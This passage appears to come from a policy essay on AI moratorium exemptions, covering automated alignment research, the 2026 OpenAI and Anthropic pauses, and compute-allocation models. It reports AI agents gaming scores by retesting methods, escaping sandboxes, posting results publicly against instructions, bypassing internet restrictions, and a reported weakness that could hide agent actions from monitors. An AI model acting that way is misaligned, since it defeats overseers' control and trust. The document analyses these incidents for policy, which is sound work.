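- submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data;
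- trained a small open-weight model, of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip;
- sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and shared the result with the other agents.

This went on for up to 48 hours. The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

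A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

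The human figure comes from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect their performance.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison between the agents and people. The agents spent their time testing and improving their ideas, which the people could not do. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy attempts, so luck inflated it. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the people in the study. The study is good evidence that agents can find useful methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than people.

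They are certainly cheap. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used for training. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 cost $1,200. The training used little computation too. A chip performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, half the speed of an H100, would do this much in half an hour:

(5 × 10¹⁴) × 1,800 = 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

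The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Running each for half an hour would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, a seventh of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold for a single run.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This matters for the access argument because it suggests that an existing model can help align a somewhat stronger one. However, the score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the model's results on, and the two models were much closer in ability than an existing model and a superintelligence would be.

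Scher and colleagues don't think a short halt would be long enough, even if agents can do in two days what might take people months. They doubt that early human-level systems would be able or willing to solve the alignment problem, and they point out that no company has published a detailed plan for automating alignment research. A pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, they think, but it might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, they expect that governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

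The August study doesn't remove their main doubt. Its agents worked on failures that a benchmark can score, so they always knew whether a change had helped. Much of the work on superintelligence would involve judging systems that people don't fully understand, where an agent could make a mistake or deceive people unnoticed. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to such work. They also fear that the harder failures will appear only in tasks lasting days, in which case agents could try far fewer ideas and safety might improve more slowly than capability. A moratorium on capability research would at least keep that gap from widening.

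Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually retesting the same method to get a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to hide what they did.

Carlsmith gives automation a much larger role than Scher and colleagues do. He argues that human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so a halt that relied on them might have to last a very long time. He wants any agreement to provide explicitly for automated research, including enough computation and access to sufficiently capable models. On current evidence it makes sense to allow this research, because it can already fix some real failures, but that isn't a good reason to set an early end date for the moratorium.

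Automated research also creates the most obvious loophole. If somebody replaced the deception benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics, the same agents would search for ways to make models better at those subjects. The study's rules reject methods that make a model less capable, but they allow methods that make it more capable. The system that finds safety methods therefore isn't easy to separate from capability research, even if the finished methods are.

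### Signs that a company is misusing the exemption

Researchers already have reasons to label capability work as safety research. Ren and colleagues mention companies' public relations and the wish to please grant-makers. They add that people often accept a paper as safety research just because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A moratorium would give researchers a much stronger reason, since the label could decide whether a project was legal.

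Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who found an unapproved training method in a monitored run would treat it as evidence of forbidden research. This test wouldn't work for exempt safety projects, which often exist to find new training methods. Inspectors would have to look at what the methods do and what the company does with them.

They could begin with the score that the researchers are trying to improve. A team might describe its work as scalable oversight while rewarding its model for correct answers on GPQA, the set of graduate science questions in the table. Since GPQA scores closely follow general capability, the team would have to show that it had improved supervision and not just the model's knowledge of science. Automated research makes this easier to check if agents must record each method and its purpose before they see the results, as they did in the August study. An inspector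 could then compare the stated purpose with the code.

Inspectors could also test the model's capabilities before and after the project, using questions that the company hadn't chosen. The tests would need many questions. With 300 questions and a model that gets about 60% right, the margin of error is around 5.5 points for each result, so the before and after ranges would overlap unless the model improved by about 11 points. With the full 14,042 questions of the knowledge test that Chen and colleagues sampled, an improvement of about 1.6 points would be enough. A rise would not prove bad faith, because reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have produced one too. But if project after project raised capability without improving safety, the company would need to explain why.

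How a company uses its results may reveal more about whether the research was for safety than the experiment itself does. A company with a real safety improvement has good reason to share it with regulators and other developers, especially if nobody can release a stronger competing model. Inspectors should be suspicious if the company keeps the method secret, moves the safety team's staff and chips to product work, or uses the method mainly to make training cheaper. Another warning sign would be models that become steadily more capable during the halt when no approved project explains the gains.

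A foreign government would find most of this hard to see, since its rival could refuse access to protect secrets. Even full access would not reveal a researcher on a genuine safety project who realised how to train a much better model, wrote nothing down and waited for the moratorium to end.

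## What companies stopped and kept running in the pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work, mostly because models had got past the controls meant to contain them, and each had to decide what to keep running. No moratorium has yet forced a company to make that choice, so their decisions are the closest thing so far to a test of the three exclusions.

### OpenAI's halt to a long-running model

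In one pause, OpenAI stopped only its internal use of a single model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes it as a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI was using it internally on a limited scale when the model began to work around its restrictions. In one test it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in, and published the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but others had already seen the training method it contained and used it to set records in a public contest.

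OpenAI then stopped internal use of the model. It didn't say how long the halt lasted, but it had restored limited access several weeks before the July post. In the meantime, it built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and trained the model further to retain its instructions during long tasks.

OpenAI stopped people from using a trained model but continued to train it. Most moratorium proposals would do the opposite. OpenAI's approach makes sense if the danger lies in how a model behaves and more training can correct that behaviour. Proponents of a moratorium worry more about a model's capabilities, which more training usually increases.

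### OpenAI's pause in July and August

The attack on Hugging Face led to a much wider halt. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This halted some inference with existing models, an activity that a moratorium is supposed to leave alone.

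OpenAI restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly and then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and evaluations to collect evidence that its safeguards worked. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

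A separate restriction covered Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of these projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The pause also applied to safety and alignment work, but OpenAI was moving that work first.

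OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, said that the largest run had restarted on 28 August, that OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, and that Astra would be available soon. OpenAI also wrote that it believed, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That could justify treating products differently from research, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason for doing so.

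### Anthropic's halt to evaluations and risky training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports a pause in safety work. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones too. It had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

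Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by the end of August. Outside testers now have to try to break out of the sandbox before they begin, check that each task is solvable, and monitor the model as it works. The environment should have no internet access unless a test requires it. Anthropic wrote that these rules don't apply to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5, and reported no interruption to its products.

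Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These are the tasks a model practises on. It used the time to build a classifier that can detect when a model tries to escape. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

In an earlier slowdown, in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped working on most new features. Customers could still use Claude but had to wait for improvements, much as they would under a moratorium that exempted existing systems.

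One of Anthropic's safety experiments looked riskier than the evaluations the company paused. Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, to find out whether this caused worse misbehaviour elsewhere. In tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, but it had no real systems to reach because another language model was simulating all of its tools. Some of the tests imitated incidents that had become public in July and August, so Anthropic probably did part of this work while it held back ordinary evaluations. A rule against building dangerous models would have stopped this experiment, even though the model could attack only simulated systems.

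### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's next pause was the broadest, at least in its wording. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in its internet restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further, but it would never resume training the model involved.

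OpenAI had taken about two and a half hours to stop the original run after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes procedures the company had announced in August, under which staff should immediately pause a training run or evaluation if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If a company can miss its own deadline by two hours, a regulator shouldn't assume that an order to stop will take effect at once.

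OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" with its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The reference to internal inference suggests that customers could still use the best models with tools during the pause, although the September wording, taken literally, could have covered them too.

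To meet its own condition for restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that one was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The agents were models using tools, so OpenAI must either have used weaker models than those it had paused or made an exception. A law that paused the same activities would have to allow such tests, or nobody could collect the evidence needed to lift the pause.

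OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, when training had been running again for three weeks without internet access. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

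### Why products kept running

The table compares the four main halts.

| Halt | What stopped | What continued or restarted early | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Internal use of one long-running model | Further training of that model | Not given |
| OpenAI, July and August | Tool-using inference in research clusters, reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations, and safety work as it moved to secure systems | Two weeks for models meant for release, and until 28 August for the largest run |
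| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Use of released models, and lower-risk training | Brief for internal evaluations, and several weeks for training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Break-out tests by AI agents and, apparently, use by customers | 11 days |

Neither company reported taking a product off sale. Both stopped some dangerous-capability evaluations, and OpenAI also stopped some uses of models it had already trained. Manheim listed existing systems and safety research among the activities that would be safe from a ban. The companies protected existing systems only as products for paying customers, and they interrupted safety research when it was the source of the danger.

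The companies may have kept their products running because they had better safeguards than research models, or because they bring in most of the companies' money. Either reason would lead to the same choice, so we can't tell from the pauses which one applied. A government might choose differently. Under the US bill, for example, it could order a company to change or disable a dangerous system even if that system was earning billions.

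The pauses were also much shorter than most proposed moratoriums. Researchers can wait 11 days and catch up afterwards, but over several years a company would lose them or give them other work. The pauses were voluntary, so each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and its decision did not bind competitors. They were also responses to incidents and ended when the company had repaired its defences, whereas a moratorium meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence would not end because sandboxes had improved.

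Two companies that wanted their safety evaluations to continue still suspended some of them. A legal exemption for safety research would therefore need a way to stop an exempt project quickly and let it restart once the problem is fixed.

### What a paused company could do with its chips

A moratorium lasting years would leave a company with a great many chips that it had bought for training. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes four options from the group for pacing a company. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a government could require:

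- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computation serving customers;
- minimum shares of computation, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a lag, such as nine months, on the models a company uses for its own AI research;
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

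Only the pause stops capability research completely. The minimum shares in the example would leave up to 5% of computation for such research, and the other two options would slow it. Gan calls the pause "all inference" and adds a variant, "pause with safety", in which the computation freed from capability research goes to safety research.

Suppose a company uses 50% of its computation for customers, 40% for capability research and 10% for safety research. In Gan's scenario, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A month's work adds this much:

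knowledge per month = 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

Half of the learning at the usual 5% share needs no dedicated computation, because people also learn by studying models in use. After 12 months, the danger from any later model would be multiplied by e^(−12 × knowledge per month). The table applies this to the example.

| | Before the pause | All inference | Pause with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
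| Customers | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Capability research | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety research | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Danger remaining after a year of learning | 29% | 60% | 12% |

"All inference" doubles the computation for customers but ends dedicated safety research, so people learn less in a year than they would have without a pause. "Pause with safety" keeps customers' computation the same and gives safety research five times as much as before. Gan's assumptions affect the percentages in the last row but not their direction. A government that wanted to keep existing systems running and use the pause for safety research would have to specify how the freed 40% is used.

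Under "all inference", an inspector must verify that no computation trains or improves models. This is the simpler check, except that reinforcement learning is hard to tell from inference. The inspector would also have to make sure that the company was not using its "customer" computation to generate data for a later model. The rule would need to say whether monitoring is allowed, since it is neither serving customers nor, strictly, safety research. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation it covers. If that held for every customer, monitoring would use about 17% of the total computation.

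Under "pause with safety", an inspector must verify that dedicated capability research has stopped and that the safety computation is really used for safety research. The second check is much harder because the two kinds of research are difficult to separate, and small errors matter. If the company secretly used a fifth of its safety computation for capability research, that would be 10% of its total computation, a quarter of what capability research had before. In Gan's scenario, the speed of research rises with the square root of its computation, so capability research would continue at half its former speed.

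### Whether a limit on danger and a limit on delay can both hold

Gan's main question is whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how long each step in capability is delayed, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan finds that nobody can guarantee both without knowing that safety research is at least moderately productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

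The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, both figures from the AI Futures Project. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would create a danger of 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would be about 94% likely within the first month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, so the company needs enough safety knowledge to reduce the danger by a factor of about 57:

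knowledge needed = ln(2.82 ÷ 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

If the company put all its computation into safety research, it would gain about 0.236 a month and need 17.2 months. With the 12-month delay that the deadline allows, it has 30 months in total. To keep both promises, it needs safety research to be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). Below that, the company would fail under any rule, because even 30 months of nothing but safety research would be too little.

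Gan then describes a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops new models along its original path, a year late. Its computation doubles every six months, so by then it has quadrupled and capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest goes to safety research. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%.

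This leaves customers with no computation for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years' service. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a milder version needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and reduces the loss to 4.1%, but customers still lose service during those months. A policy designed to make the best use of a pause for safety would therefore withdraw existing systems from the public, at least temporarily, which hardly any supporter of a moratorium has proposed.

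Gan's results depend on the strong assumptions that the company obeys the rule, that what people learn from weaker models protects them equally well from stronger ones, and that the danger ends when the final model is complete. He estimated the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the risk would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Treating that system as a 12-month pause at the start was his own assumption. A lower starting risk would not change the 57% and 69% figures, because Gan scales the ceiling down with it.

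The most important condition of Gan's policy for a moratorium is that computation keeps growing while the company waits. The MIRI draft would allow only a modest expansion in chips. Without growth in computation, capability research would need its full original share to follow the old path, leaving much less for safety research. Gan's policy also ends with the systems that a permanent ban would prohibit, so supporters of a ban can use his arithmetic for the length of a pause but not for what comes after it.

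### Whether customers or capability research should give up computation

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines where the extra computation should come from if a regulator wants more safety research without a complete halt. In the paper, it can come from customers or from capability research, and the regulator limits how much service customers may lose.

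Taking computation from capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the computation that capability research will no longer need once the final model exists. Gan finds that taking computation from customers instead causes a smaller loss if they would get more than about 63.5% of all computation after that point. In his scenario, customers start with 45% and would get 95% if all the freed computation could serve them at once, so the computation should come from their share. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving customers and their share stayed at 45%, it should come from capability research.

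The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of computation, because each cut then causes less delay. Gan cites one frontier company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on computation went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research is the better source of computation even if customers could use everything the cuts freed.

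Moving computation from customers to safety research can reduce the risk a good deal without slowing capability research. If customers give up about two months' worth of normal service over the 18 months, mostly early on, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with the lower starting estimate. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. These results come from the same scenario as before, with a single company and an assumed value for customer service.

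A moratorium would settle part of this question by stopping capability research. In the example where customers use 50% of the computation, capability research 40% and safety research 10%, safety research could grow to five times its size without taking any computation from customers. Any further growth would reduce the computation available for existing systems, and a government that had promised to protect both those systems and safety research would have to choose between them.
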